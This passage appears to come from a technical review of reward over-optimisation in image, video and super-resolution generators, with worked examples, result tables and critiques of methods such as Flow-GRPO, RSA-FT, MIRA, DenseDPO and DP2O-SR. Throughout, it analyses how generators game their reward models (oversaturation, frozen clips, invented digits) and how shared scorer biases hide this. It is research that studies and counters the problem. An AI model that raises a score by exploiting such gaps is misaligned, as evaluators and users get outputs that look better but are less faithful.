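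3. At intervals, GPT-4o checks the pictures for early signs of collapse. If it finds them, the program drops the weak scorer responsible and returns to an earlier saved version of the generator.
4. Once only strong scorers remain, the program looks for dominating pictures among the new ones and uses those as targets.

The fixed frontier gives each prompt a target that the generator has already reached, which should prevent training toward impossible scores. The last part weakens this protection, because a new picture that exploits both ICT and HP at once can become a target.

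Ba and colleagues count how many pictures score higher than the untuned generator's on every scorer, and how many score lower on every scorer. If the scorers were unrelated and training had no effect, about 25% of pictures would score higher on both scorers when two are used, and about 6% would score higher on all of them when four are used.

| Version | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
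|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed frontier only | 34.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Fixed frontier and GPT-4o check | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| New pictures as targets only | 21.5% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| Without optimal transport | 18.2% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Full method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Training on HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |

The full method did best, but fewer than half of its pictures beat the untuned generator's on both of the scorers it ended up training on. Only 43.6% beat them on CLIP.

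Training used all of these scores. Ba and colleagues also had ten people compare pictures for prompt faithfulness and visual appeal. The full method won 76.3% of comparisons with the untuned generator and 79.6% with a generator trained on a weighted sum of the four scorers. It won only 61.3% against a generator trained on HP alone, so choosing a better scorer may account for much of the improvement.

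The study may also be smaller than reported. Ba and colleagues say they used 300 prompts, but all seven win rates they report match a whole number of wins out of 93. If there were only 93 comparisons, the win over HP would be 57 out of 93, which is only modest evidence of a real difference.

#### Pairwise comparisons and paired prompts

Pref-GRPO, another method from 2025, rewards a picture for the comparisons it wins rather than its absolute score. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) group it with methods that stabilise training by increasing the variance of the reward.

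Using win rates instead of raw scores reduces the influence of a single inflated score but magnifies small differences. Suppose four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.320. The usual group formula gives them advantages of −0.70, −0.58, −0.45 and 1.73, so the highest score dominates. If the higher-scoring picture wins each comparison, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The differences of 0.001 among the first three pictures, which may be noise, now produce much larger differences in advantage. Win rates also don't correct a bias that applies to every comparison. If a judge always picks the more saturated picture, the most saturated one still gets the highest win rate.

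Shen and colleagues introduced SRPO in the same year. Mao and colleagues say it uses paired positive and negative prompts. If a method rewards the difference between a picture's scores under the two prompts, any bonus the picture gets under both will cancel out. SRPO's score didn't rise in Chen and colleagues' comparison, so the comparison doesn't show whether SRPO can keep quality while raising the score.

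### Using the same reward more cautiously

#### A flattened reward

Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Their method, RSA-FT, replaces the score of a picture with the lowest score among its close neighbours:

r_flat(x) = min r(x + δ), for all changes δ no larger than ρ

Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so the program takes one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. It also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that makes the pictures score worse. It then calculates the gradient from this worsened version and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

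Flattening the reward can suppress narrow quirks of a scorer, but not a general bias towards vivid colour. If a faint pattern earns a high score only when every pixel is exactly right, nearby images score low, so the pattern's flattened reward is also low. In the saturation example, the score is 0.405s, and the lowest score within a distance ρ is 0.405(s − ρ). Flattening subtracts 0.405ρ everywhere and leaves the slope unchanged, so training would increase saturation exactly as before.

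Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2 with several direct-gradient methods. The table shows results for two of them, AlignProp and DRTune.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.35 | 0.032 |
| With flattening over pictures | 30.98 | 21.22 | 0.453 |
| With flattening over weights | 31.56 | 21.43 | 0.511 |
| With both | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
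| DRTune | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
| With flattening over pictures | 35.09 | 21.83 | 0.878 |
| With flattening over weights | 34.81 | 21.83 | 0.853 |
| With both | 35.57 | 21.92 | 0.903 |

(Another of their tables gives slightly lower scores for plain AlignProp on HPSv2.1 and PickScore, and an ImageReward score of 1.452 instead of 0.903 for DRTune with both changes.)

AlignProp improved greatly with flattening, but the score closest to the training target improved too, so flattening may have helped mainly by making a weak training run more effective. With DRTune, which already worked well, PickScore rose by only 0.01. Flattening also didn't consistently keep the generator near its starting point. The FID between tuned and untuned outputs fell from 76 to 49 with ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 with DRTune.

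As evidence for the theory, Kim and Sim report that PickScore and ImageReward fell as the reward became steeper around the generated pictures, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. These correlations don't show that steepness caused the decline, because the measurements come from training with a single method, during which many things change together. Kim and Sim also ran a comparison with 17 people, which they say supports the theory but is too small for definite conclusions.

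Zhou and colleagues found a related weakness in HPSv2.1. When they finished the same partly denoised picture with different numbers of steps, the content stayed similar, but fine details and textures changed, and so did the score. Their method finishes each picture in several ways, calculates its advantage within the group for each way, and adds the results. This reduces the influence of details that appear in only one version, but details that appear in every version still count in full. Their tests use other reward models, which may score the same details highly.

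#### A constraint while the picture is being made

Some methods leave the generator's weights unchanged and search for a better starting point for each picture. Direct noise optimization (DNO) follows the score's gradient to adjust the random noise used in sampling. It limits how unusual the noise can become, but a small change in noise can produce a very different picture. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) therefore tries to limit how much the picture itself changes.

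MIRA minimises

−r(x) + β · (S_0 − S)

where r(x) is the picture's score. S adds up the squared size of the generator's denoising signal over all the steps, with a weight for each step, and S_0 is the same sum for the original noise. The difference stands in for a KL divergence that would be impractical to calculate. It is a rough substitute, because a true KL divergence can't be negative and this difference can. Zhai and colleagues leave the question of how closely it follows the true value to future work.

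In the clearest test, the reward is for brightness while the prompt asks for a black animal. After 50 rounds of optimisation, DNO produces an overly white, unrealistic picture. MIRA's picture also becomes brighter, but it still shows a recognisable animal that fits the prompt. When the reward is for darkness and the prompt asks for a white cat, DNO turns the picture almost completely black and loses the cat.

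The average scores for ordinary animal prompts show how much MIRA gives up:

| Reward | Untuned | DNO | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −0.12 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Darkness | 0.09 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 5.37 | 9.04 | 5.65 |
| PickScore | 20.4 | 25.6 | 21.2 |

MIRA kept most of the gain in brightness but only about 8% of DNO's gain on the LAION aesthetic score. Generating 50 ordinary pictures and keeping the best gave a higher aesthetic score (6.11) and took 1.6 minutes instead of five.

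GPT-4o preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80% of comparisons when both methods optimised the aesthetic score. However, Zhai and colleagues had instructed GPT-4o to avoid overly vibrant colours and extreme sharpening, which are typical of over-optimised pictures. The human results are more convincing because the 100 volunteers chose the picture they personally preferred for the prompt. They chose MIRA over DNO 80.3% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 55.8% with the larger SDXL. Over-optimised pictures are also easy to beat. For the comparison with untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, Zhai and colleagues report only GPT-4o's judgement, which favoured MIRA 60% of the time when it optimised the aesthetic score.

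### When the judge shares the scorer's taste

Researchers often check for reward hacking with a second reward model that wasn't used in training. The check works only if the second model doesn't share the weakness that training exploited. Suppose the second model learned from similar choices and gives 0.3 points per standard deviation of saturation, instead of the 0.405 in the saturation example. Training at β = 0.1 raised average saturation by about 4.05 standard deviations, so the second model's average score would rise by about 1.2, even though people like the resulting pictures much less.

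A second scorer can still catch a quirk of the first, such as a strange texture that only the first rewards. Kim and Sim acknowledge that such tests are meaningful only when the scorers have different weaknesses. There is good reason to doubt that PickScore and HPSv2 do, since both started from CLIP and learned from people's choices between generated pictures. Ba and colleagues' joint measures have the same limit, because they expose a bad picture only if at least one scorer gives it a low score.

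The results for Flow-GRPO may already contain an example. In Shao and colleagues' figures, training on PickScore without the penalty improved scores on DeQA, ImageReward, LAION-Aesthetics and UnifiedReward. Yet when Mao and colleagues had experts judge pictures from a generator trained with Flow-GRPO on PickScore, the experts rated their image quality below that of the untuned generator's pictures. The two studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion, so this is not a controlled comparison, but we would expect this disagreement if the scorers all missed the same flaws.

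Human raters can share it too. If the people who supplied the training data chose quickly, raters who choose just as quickly will approve of the tuned pictures for the same reason and miss the same slack guitar strings. Neither Mao and colleagues nor Zhai and colleagues report how long their raters looked.

Giving raters more time would help less if they were asked only which picture they prefer, since they may forgive an error they notice. Mao and colleagues asked about quality separately from aesthetics, which revealed a loss of quality that the aesthetics question alone would have hidden. If their expert raters were hurried, the true loss was probably larger than the measured one.

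## Video: experiments on appearance, motion and physics

A video can show something physically impossible even when every frame looks right. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) had the generator Runway Gen 3 continue a scene in which someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. Each frame of the generated clip was sharp and realistic, but a candle appeared as soon as the flame touched the water, and the match lit it.

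A viewer can notice such an error only by comparing one moment with another. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames, and few people step through them. Even in still pictures, viewers needed extra time to notice badly constructed objects, and in a clip the evidence may disappear before they have looked at it properly.

Judges of video also have to consider how much things move, how smoothly, and how realistically. These criteria can conflict, since a clip in which nothing moves is perfectly smooth.

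### How a video reward model works

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, built a reward model called VideoReward. They used 12 generators to make 108,000 clips, each three to six seconds long, and paired them into 182,000 comparisons. Three hired annotators judged each pair on visual quality, motion quality and match with the text, choosing the better clip or declaring a tie on each. A reviewer settled disagreements.

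VideoReward is a small vision-language model trained on these choices. It uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows for ties:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + θ · exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula for the probability that B wins is the same with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. At θ = 5, the value Liu and colleagues chose, two clips with equal scores tie two thirds of the time and each wins one sixth of the time. A model trained with the ordinary formula often gave very different scores to clips that people had called equal.

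The model receives the video first and scores its visual and motion quality before receiving the prompt, so the prompt can't influence those two scores. It scores text match last. In earlier designs, the same clip could get a different visual-quality score when paired with a different prompt.

VideoReward receives only two frames per second. If a hand has a sixth finger for a fifth of a second, there is a 40% chance that one of those frames shows it. VideoReward may therefore miss an error that the annotators saw.

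#### Agreement with people

Liu and colleagues tested VideoReward on 26,500 pairs of clips, most from newer generators than older benchmarks used. The last column shows how well random scores do when ties count.

| Question | VideoReward, ties left out | VideoReward, ties included | Random scores, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 75.7% | 59.7% | 47.4% |
| Motion quality | 74.7% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
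| Text match | 72.2% | 53.8% | 37.3% |

With ties included, the test uses the tie cutoff that gives each scorer its best result. A scorer with no information about the clips does best by calling nearly every pair a tie. The last column therefore suggests that annotators declared a tie on motion in about 59% of pairs, compared with 47% for visual quality and 37% for text match. Either the clips often moved about equally well, or people found differences in motion hard to judge. VideoReward was only seven percentage points better on motion than a scorer that always called a tie.

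VisionReward, the best of the three competing scorers, was right on 59% to 61% of pairs on each question, excluding ties. The comparison favours VideoReward because VideoReward's team collected the test labels and asked the same questions as in training. On another group's benchmark of older, two-second clips, the two scorers were almost equal, at 72.9% and 72.4%.

The motion score also combines several criteria, as the guidelines told annotators to consider stability between frames, agreement with physical laws, the beauty and clarity of the movement, and whether there was enough of it. A smooth clip of a ball rolling uphill could beat a jerky one of a ball rolling downhill, and the recorded choice wouldn't show that the physics was wrong.

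#### What training against VideoReward does

Liu and colleagues used VideoReward to choose the better clip in each training pair, and tuned a generator on those choices with direct preference optimization (DPO). They tried one version in which the penalty for moving away from the reference model weakened at higher noise levels, as the mathematics of their flow-matching generator implies, and another in which the penalty stayed constant. The table shows how often VideoReward scored the tuned generator's clips above the original's.

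| Penalty | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying | 88% | 91% | 28% |
| Constant | 91% | 81% | 68% |

The varying penalty produced clips that scored well on appearance and motion but ignored much of the prompt. The constant penalty avoided this, and Liu and colleagues report that human judges supported the result. But both the choices used for training and the win rates in the table came from VideoReward. On VBench, a separate set of automatic tests, the overall quality score fell from 84.4 to 84.2 after training with the constant penalty, despite the 91% win rate on visual quality.

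Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward's scores can stay high after people see a marked drop in quality. They attribute this to the scorer being differentiable. But their DPO runs used VideoReward only to choose between clips and did not use its gradient, and they still describe the run with the varying penalty as reward hacking.

### Whether annotators favour clips with little motion

*DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on preference data makes video generators produce less motion. Current generators are good at clean, slow clips, but their fast clips often contain distorted limbs or flicker, so people who choose the cleaner clip tend to pick the slower one.

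This could happen even if nobody likes slow clips. Suppose 20% of slow clips and 60% of fast clips contain a visible error. Judges pick the clip without an error, and toss a coin if both or neither have one. The slow clip then wins

0.8 × 0.6 + ½ · (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 70%

of comparisons. The generator can win more often either by fixing its errors or by slowing down, and slowing down is probably easier.

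The results of ordinary DPO training fit this account. Wu and colleagues had people compare 30,000 pairs of five-second clips and kept about 10,000 pairs after removing ties. Training on those choices improved nearly every measure except the amount of motion. On 419 prompts about human actions, VBench's motion score fell from 83.7 to 72.6. In one example, a dancer's limbs were no longer deformed after training, but the dancer barely moved.

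A drop in motion after training is only indirect evidence of what annotators chose. Wu and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from VisionReward's developers, who found that people's overall preferences correlated negatively with object movement and positively with smoothness. This correlation could reflect a dislike of movement itself or of the errors that come with it. Wu and colleagues don't report how often their own annotators chose the slower clip, or how many errors the slow and fast clips contained.

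The instructions may also have contributed, because they listed text match, visual quality and consistency over time as criteria, but not the amount of motion. An annotator who chose a clean, nearly still clip over a lively one with a distorted arm was following the instructions.

#### Comparing clips with matched motion

To remove the difference in motion, Wu and colleagues made both clips in a pair from the same real video. For each clip, they mixed the video with different random noise, as in flow-matching training, at a noise level between 0.65 and 0.8, and had the generator denoise the result. This method skips most of the early denoising steps, which largely determine the overall movement, so both clips follow the movement in the real video and differ mainly in detail.

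In the full method, DenseDPO, annotators also compare the two clips second by second. In more than 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one second. A single label for such a pair would reward the winning clip's bad seconds along with its good ones.

The table shows results on 128 prompts that call for difficult motion. VBench supplies the first column and VisionReward the others.

| Training | Motion (VBench) | Motion | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Text match |
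|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 0.680 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.770 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.3 | 0.535 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.867 |
| Matched motion, one label per clip | 84.7 | 0.652 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.843 |
| DenseDPO | 85.4 | 0.680 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.863 |

The third row is the best evidence for the low-motion bias. The prompts and training method are the same as in ordinary DPO, but the clips in each pair move in similar ways, and most of the loss of motion disappears.

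Training on examples with more motion probably doesn't explain the difference by itself. The matched clips came from real videos that Wu and colleagues had selected partly for their motion, but fine-tuning the generator directly on those videos barely changed VBench's motion score, which went from 84.2 to 83.3.

Matching the motion lowered visual quality somewhat compared with ordinary DPO, and some example frames were oversaturated. Wu and colleagues suggest this happens because DPO pushes the generator away from the losing clip, including the parts that were fine. In matched pairs, those parts are nearly the same in both clips. Labelling each second separately reduces the problem, because seconds without a clear winner no longer affect training.

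DenseDPO matched ordinary DPO's quality with 10,000 labelled pairs instead of 30,000. In direct comparisons, people judged that DenseDPO's clips had considerably more motion and were about as good in other respects. The evidence for the gain in motion therefore doesn't come only from automatic scorers.

#### Scoring a frozen clip

Wu and colleagues also tested whether video reward models give higher scores to clips without motion. They made a frozen version of each of 10,000 generated clips by repeating a single frame for the full five seconds. VisionReward scored the frozen version above the original 68% to 71% of the time, depending on which frame they repeated. VideoReward did so 18% to 20% of the time.

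VideoReward takes a simple average of its separate scores, while VisionReward combines its scores using weights fitted to people's overall choices. If people tended to choose slower clips because those had fewer errors, the fitted weights would penalise motion even in a clip without errors. A generator trained on VisionReward's overall score could then raise that score by making clips that barely move.

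Scorers also have trouble with longer clips. On matched pairs, VideoReward agreed with people on 72% of one-second segments but only 60% of five-second clips. OpenAI's general-purpose model o3 dropped from 70% to 53%, but reached 71% on the full clips when it judged them one second at a time and took a majority vote. Judging each second separately suits brief errors but is less suitable for actions that last longer than a second. Wu and colleagues say o3 still did not understand complex movements such as cartwheels.

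### Testing physical correctness

Motion in a generated video can look smooth and still break the laws of physics. Two benchmarks from 2025 measure this. Physics-IQ compares generated clips with footage of real experiments, while VideoPhy-2 relies on people's ratings of whether the events are physically plausible.

#### Physics-IQ

Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 physical experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They gave each generator the beginning of a film, or its last frame before the event, and compared the five seconds it generated next with the real footage.

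One of the four measures is the overlap between the areas where something moves in the two clips:

overlap = area that moves in both clips / area that moves in either clip

If a real ball and a generated ball each cross 100 pixels and share 50 of them, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The other measures cover when things move, how much movement occurs in each place, and how closely the pixels match. Because even real experiments vary, the researchers filmed each one twice and scored the agreement between the two films as 100.

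They also measured visual realism by showing Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated clip and asking which was generated. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a lower figure means the generated clips looked more realistic to Gemini. The table shows four of the eight versions they tested.

| Generator | Physics-IQ score | Generated clip identified |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, given several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
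| Lumiere, given several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora's clips were the hardest to identify as generated and scored lowest on physics. This shows that generated video can look realistic without being physically accurate, although part of Sora's low score comes from cuts between camera shots, which lower the score whether or not the physics is right.

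The general relationship between realism and physics is much less clear. Across all eight versions, the more realistic ones tended to score worse on physics, but the correlation (−0.46) was not statistically significant (p = 0.249). With so few versions, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.9 to 0.4, so the data are compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a moderate positive one. Gemini is also a weak substitute for human viewers. Motamed and colleagues found that its explanations often had nothing to do with what the clips showed.

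#### VideoPhy-2

*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven generators on prompts covering 197 actions, such as playing tennis or bending an object until it breaks. Three people rated each clip from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the prompt and how physically plausible it was. They judged the physics without seeing the prompt, so a failure to follow it could not directly affect that rating. A clip passed if its average rating on each question, rounded to a whole number, was at least 4.

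The best generator, Wan2.1, passed on 32.6% of prompts, and on 21.9% of a harder subset. Sora passed on 23.3%, but was tested on only 60 clips, so its true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. A clip can fail either because its physics is wrong or because it doesn't match the prompt. For example, a clip of a ball falling correctly fails if the prompt asked for a juggler.

People also checked whether each clip followed specific physical rules. Clips broke about 40% of the rules involving conservation of mass or momentum, for example when the number of balls in a juggling scene changed. They broke fewer than 20% of the rules involving reflection or buoyancy.

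Physical plausibility was almost unrelated to the automatic measures of appearance and motion. Its correlation was 0.002 with a measure of movement and 0.09 with the LAION aesthetic score, which therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the physics ratings. Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers can't do well on the benchmark just by optimising for aesthetics and motion. That is plausible, but the correlations come from existing clips and don't show what happens when someone trains a generator on those scores.

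#### Newer generators and a corrected test

The 2025 scores are weak evidence about current generators, because developers have since replaced most of the models tested. Physics-IQ also had flaws. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 test clips had unclear prompts and 59 contained irrelevant movement. One prompt described a rotating platform when only the paintbrush on it rotated. The original scoring also gave less weight to experiments whose two real films differed more from each other.

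Rädsch and colleagues corrected these problems and rewrote the prompts to suit each generator. The new prompts explicitly request a single shot from a fixed camera, which should reduce the cuts that lowered Sora's original score. They ran the original and new tests on six newer generators, including Sora 2 and Wan 2.2. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.46, which means that the tests ranked about four of the 15 pairs of generators in opposite orders. A small lead on the original test is therefore weak evidence that one generator has better physics than another.

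### Whether preference training causes the gap

Physics-IQ and VideoPhy-2 show a gap between how good generated video looks and how well it follows physical laws. They don't show that preference training caused it, because neither study compares the same generator before and after that training. A generator may instead never have learned the physics. Bansal and colleagues, for example, attribute Wan2.1's lead to its varied training data and careful selection of videos by motion.

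In the DenseDPO paper, Wu and colleagues calculated consistency over time from VisionReward's scores for stability, physics and preservation of objects. Ordinary DPO raised it from 0.354 to 0.636. Some of that gain could come from the loss of motion, since a clip with little motion has fewer chances to break a physical law. But DenseDPO raised the score to 0.632 without reducing motion, so the loss of motion can't be the whole explanation.

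This is some evidence against the idea that preference training generally makes physics worse, but the combined score could rise because of stability alone. VisionReward also learned from human judgements, so it may miss the same violations as the annotators.

*Aligning Human Sense* (2026) likewise compares motion and other scores before and after preference training, for the generators Wan, CogVideo and ModelScope. It reports that training with its reward models brought the clips closer to human preferences. The reward models are trained on Video-Bench, a dataset whose quality ratings cover both perceptual quality and physical plausibility, so clips can agree better with the ratings without having more accurate physics.

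Researchers could get a clearer answer by running the same generator through the corrected Physics-IQ before and after preference training, and having people count the broken physical rules in both sets of clips. They would also need to compare the amount of motion, because a generator could appear to improve just by producing less of it.

### Training on physical checks

Developers can also train generators to follow physics. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) introduces NewtonRewards, which bases the reward on measurements of the clip rather than people's choices. It estimates velocity from optical flow, the apparent movement of pixels between frames, and uses visual features as a proxy for mass. Training then rewards clips in which objects accelerate at a constant rate and keep their mass.

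A falling ball shows how such a check can work. If v_t is the ball's velocity at frame t, constant acceleration means that the velocity changes by the same amount at each step:

v_{t+1} − 2v_t + v_{t−1} = 0

Velocities of 1, 2 and 3 satisfy this equation. Velocities of 1, 2 and 2 give −1, so the program can penalise the clip even if the ball looks sharp and moves smoothly. The program also needs the check on mass, because a ball that vanishes has no velocity to measure.

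According to *What about gravity in video generation?*, the method lets generators follow constant-acceleration dynamics and keep motion plausible in a range of simple Newtonian scenes. The method is harder to apply to a cartwheel or a breaking pot, where no single equation describes the correct movement. Its measurements can also be wrong, because a moving shadow can produce optical flow without any object moving.

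A reward based on correct physical rules can still have a loophole. If it checks only that a ball's acceleration is constant and its mass doesn't change, a ball hanging motionless in mid-air passes, because its acceleration is always zero. The reward must also require the ball to fall.

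## Tests against a known correct answer: restoration, medical images and training data

Restoration gives the cleanest test of accuracy because the result can be compared with the original picture. Researchers usually make the damaged copy themselves, by shrinking or blurring a sharp photograph. If a shop sign in the restored image has a letter that the original photograph lacks, the program invented it. Some test sets avoid artificial damage, such as RealSR, which pairs photographs of the same scene taken at different focal lengths.

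Most of the recent evidence comes from super-resolution, in which a program enlarges a small picture and fills in the missing detail. Developers have mostly trained these programs to match the original pictures and look realistic, not to satisfy preference judgements. Two methods from 2025, DP2O-SR and DSPO, add preference training, so they are the closest tests of its effect on accuracy.

### What the scores measure

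Four kinds of score recur in these tests:

- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, converts the squared pixel error into decibels. Higher is better.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local structure in the two pictures. Identical pictures score 1.
- LPIPS measures how far apart the two pictures are in the features that a neural network extracts from them. Lower is better.
- No-reference scores, such as MUSIQ, estimate how good the output looks without using the original.

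The first three are full-reference scores, because they need the original. But they can still miss an important error. With pixel values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

Suppose a restored picture of 512 by 512 pixels has a PSNR of 25, and a house number in it correctly reads 6. If a short added stroke turns the 6 into an 8 by changing 30 correct pixels from white to black, the PSNR falls only to about 24.85. Making the whole picture about 1% brighter could lower it as much. A no-reference score can't detect the error, because a sharp 8 looks as good as a sharp 6.

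#### Comparing the scores with people's judgements

In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores agree with people's judgments of invented content. Six generative programs restored 90 photographs, and 200 people compared the 540 results with the originals. They rated hallucination in each result from 1 (none) to 5 (severe) and were told to ignore differences in sharpness or noise alone. Each result received about 20 ratings.

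| Score | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.162 |
| SSIM | 0.010 |
| LPIPS | 0.083 |
| MUSIQ | −0.008 |
| Distance between CLIP features | 0.282 |
| Vision-language model asked for a rating | 0.497 |
| VHA | 0.618 |

The near-zero result for MUSIQ means a better-looking restoration was neither more nor less likely to be accurate. The comparison may understate how useful PSNR is, because all six programs were generative. A test that included plain, blurry enlargements would have covered a wider range of errors.

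To compute VHA, the researchers' own score, a vision-language model writes questions and short answers about the original image, such as "What word is on the sign?" and "BANK". The program then calculates how much the original and the restoration each raise the model's probability for that answer, compared with giving it no picture. If the restored sign reads "BARK", the restoration supports "BANK" less than the original does, and the hallucination score rises. A second set of questions, written about the restoration, catches additions that the original doesn't support. The method still depends on the model detecting the changed letter.

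*Hallucination Score* (Ren, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o rather than people to rate hallucination in restored images. The paper defines hallucination partly by human perception. New texture is acceptable if it wouldn't look out of place to people, but changed text or a face that looks like someone else's is not. In the paper's data, sharper pictures and pictures with higher MUSIQ scores tended to have slightly more hallucination, with correlations of about 0.2. The size of this relationship is uncertain because the ratings came from GPT-4o, and Ryou and colleagues found almost no relationship using human ratings. Neither study supports using a high no-reference score as evidence of accuracy.

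### DP2O-SR: choosing among several restorations

A generative program can restore the same small picture in many ways, depending on the random noise it starts from. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *DP2O-SR*, use those differences as training data:

1. The generator makes M restorations of the same picture, each from different noise.
2. Nine scorers rate every restoration. Three compare it with the original, and six are no-reference scorers.
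3. For each scorer, the program rescales the results so that the best restoration in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
4. The reward is half the average of the three full-reference scores plus half the average of the six no-reference scores.
5. The program pairs each of the N best restorations with each of the N worst, which gives N² pairs, and trains on them with a weighted form of Diffusion-DPO.

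For their smaller generator, based on Stable Diffusion 2, they used M = 32 and N = 8, which gives 64 pairs for each picture. For the larger one, based on FLUX, they used M = 64 and N = 4, which gives 16. The preferences in these pairs come from automated scorers trained on human ratings, not directly from people.

The combined reward can still favour a wrong character. Suppose one restoration shows a soft but correct 6, with average rescaled scores of 0.7 from the full-reference scorers and 0.2 from the others. Another shows a crisp 8, with scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The rewards are

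½ · 0.7 + ½ · 0.2 = 0.45 for the correct 6

½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.70 for the wrong 8

If these two form a pair, training makes the 8 more likely. Giving the full-reference scores more weight would help only if those scores were sensitive to the digit.

Rescaling within each group discards information about the size of the differences, as in Flow-GRPO's group comparison. The best restoration gets 1 and the worst gets 0, whether the group's LPIPS scores range from 0.400 to 0.402 or from 0.3 to 0.5.

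#### What happened to the scores

The table gives results on RealSR. Training did not use VQ-R1, a no-reference scorer, and the reward did not include PSNR or SSIM.

| Score | Better when | Stable Diffusion 2, before | After | FLUX, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ | Higher | 70.44 | 73.16 | 69.60 | 72.77 |
| Q-Align | Higher | 3.65 | 4.02 | 3.65 | 4.15 |
| VQ-R1 | Higher | 4.08 | 4.21 | 4.02 | 4.32 |
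| LPIPS | Lower | 0.415 | 0.405 | 0.400 | 0.402 |
| TOPIQ-FR | Higher | 0.476 | 0.466 | 0.482 | 0.487 |
| AFINE-FR | Lower | −0.658 | −0.333 | −0.592 | −0.610 |
| PSNR | Higher | 23.61 | 22.49 | 23.58 | 23.49 |
| SSIM | Higher | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.659 | 0.659 |

With Stable Diffusion 2, every no-reference score improved, but four of the five full-reference scores got worse, including two that were part of the reward, TOPIQ-FR and AFINE-FR. The drop in PSNR means about 29% more squared error. This is fairly direct evidence that training on a half-and-half reward can make images look better while making them less faithful to the reference.

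With FLUX, the same method improved the appearance scores about as much and left fidelity almost unchanged. Wu and colleagues attribute the general loss of PSNR and SSIM to the perception-distortion trade-off, but a program has to give up accuracy for appearance only when it is already at the limit of that trade-off. The FLUX version evidently had room to improve its appearance without losing much accuracy. The two generators differ in size, design and training settings, so the comparison doesn't show which difference preserved FLUX's fidelity.

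People preferred the tuned restorations 67.5% of the time with Stable Diffusion 2 and 69.5% with FLUX. For each generator, ten participants saw the damaged picture and two restorations, and chose the better high-quality version of the damaged picture. They did not see the original, so they could reject a restoration that clearly contradicted the damaged picture but could not tell if a plausible digit was wrong.

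Preference training can also correct a wrongly restored digit. In one example, the untuned FLUX version restored the faces of two dice as 9, while the original shows 6. After training, the model produced the correct 6 from the same starting noise. In another, training with Stable Diffusion 2 repaired a badly distorted letter "m". These examples suggest that preference training doesn't always sacrifice accuracy for appearance, but Wu and colleagues selected them and don't report how often training corrected or introduced such errors.

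Training also made the quality of the results more consistent. Across ten restorations of the same picture, the standard deviation of MUSIQ fell from 2.15 to 0.93 with FLUX. This is convenient for users, but if the content also becomes more uniform, someone who reruns the program to check a doubtful number may get the same wrong answer each time.

### DSPO: judging objects instead of whole pictures

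A restored image can win a comparison overall and still be worse in one area. *DSPO* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the preferred image is sharper in most places but has invented detail in one area, where the rejected image is better. Ordinary preference training rewards that invented detail along with the rest of the preferred image.

The method evaluates each object separately. The program makes four restorations with different settings, and a segmentation network divides them into regions. In the version with human judges, ten image specialists choose the best and worst restoration of each region. Training applies the DPO loss only inside that region and weights it by the region's area.

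In the second part of the method, a captioning model describes each restored region, and judges mark the descriptions that don't fit the damaged picture. If the restoration has added feathers to a stone carving, for example, the description might mention a bird. The program then uses the marked descriptions as negative prompts, which list what the generator should avoid.

This guidance is better suited to objects than to small text. The judges ranked only the five largest regions in each of 500 pictures. Because regions are weighted by area, a number plate covering 0.5% of the picture gets only 0.5% of the weight, even if the plate is the reason someone wants the picture restored. A caption such as "a white car" is also correct whatever characters are on the plate.

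In a controlled comparison, Cai and colleagues also trained one version of the generator on four no-reference automatic scores, another on four full-reference scores, and a third on all eight. The results below are for DRealSR, another set of real photographs.

| Training target | PSNR | LPIPS | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.92 | 0.297 | 64.65 |
| Appearance only | 25.36 | 0.353 | 68.64 |
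| Fidelity only | 28.57 | 0.286 | 62.76 |
| Both | 27.97 | 0.287 | 65.82 |

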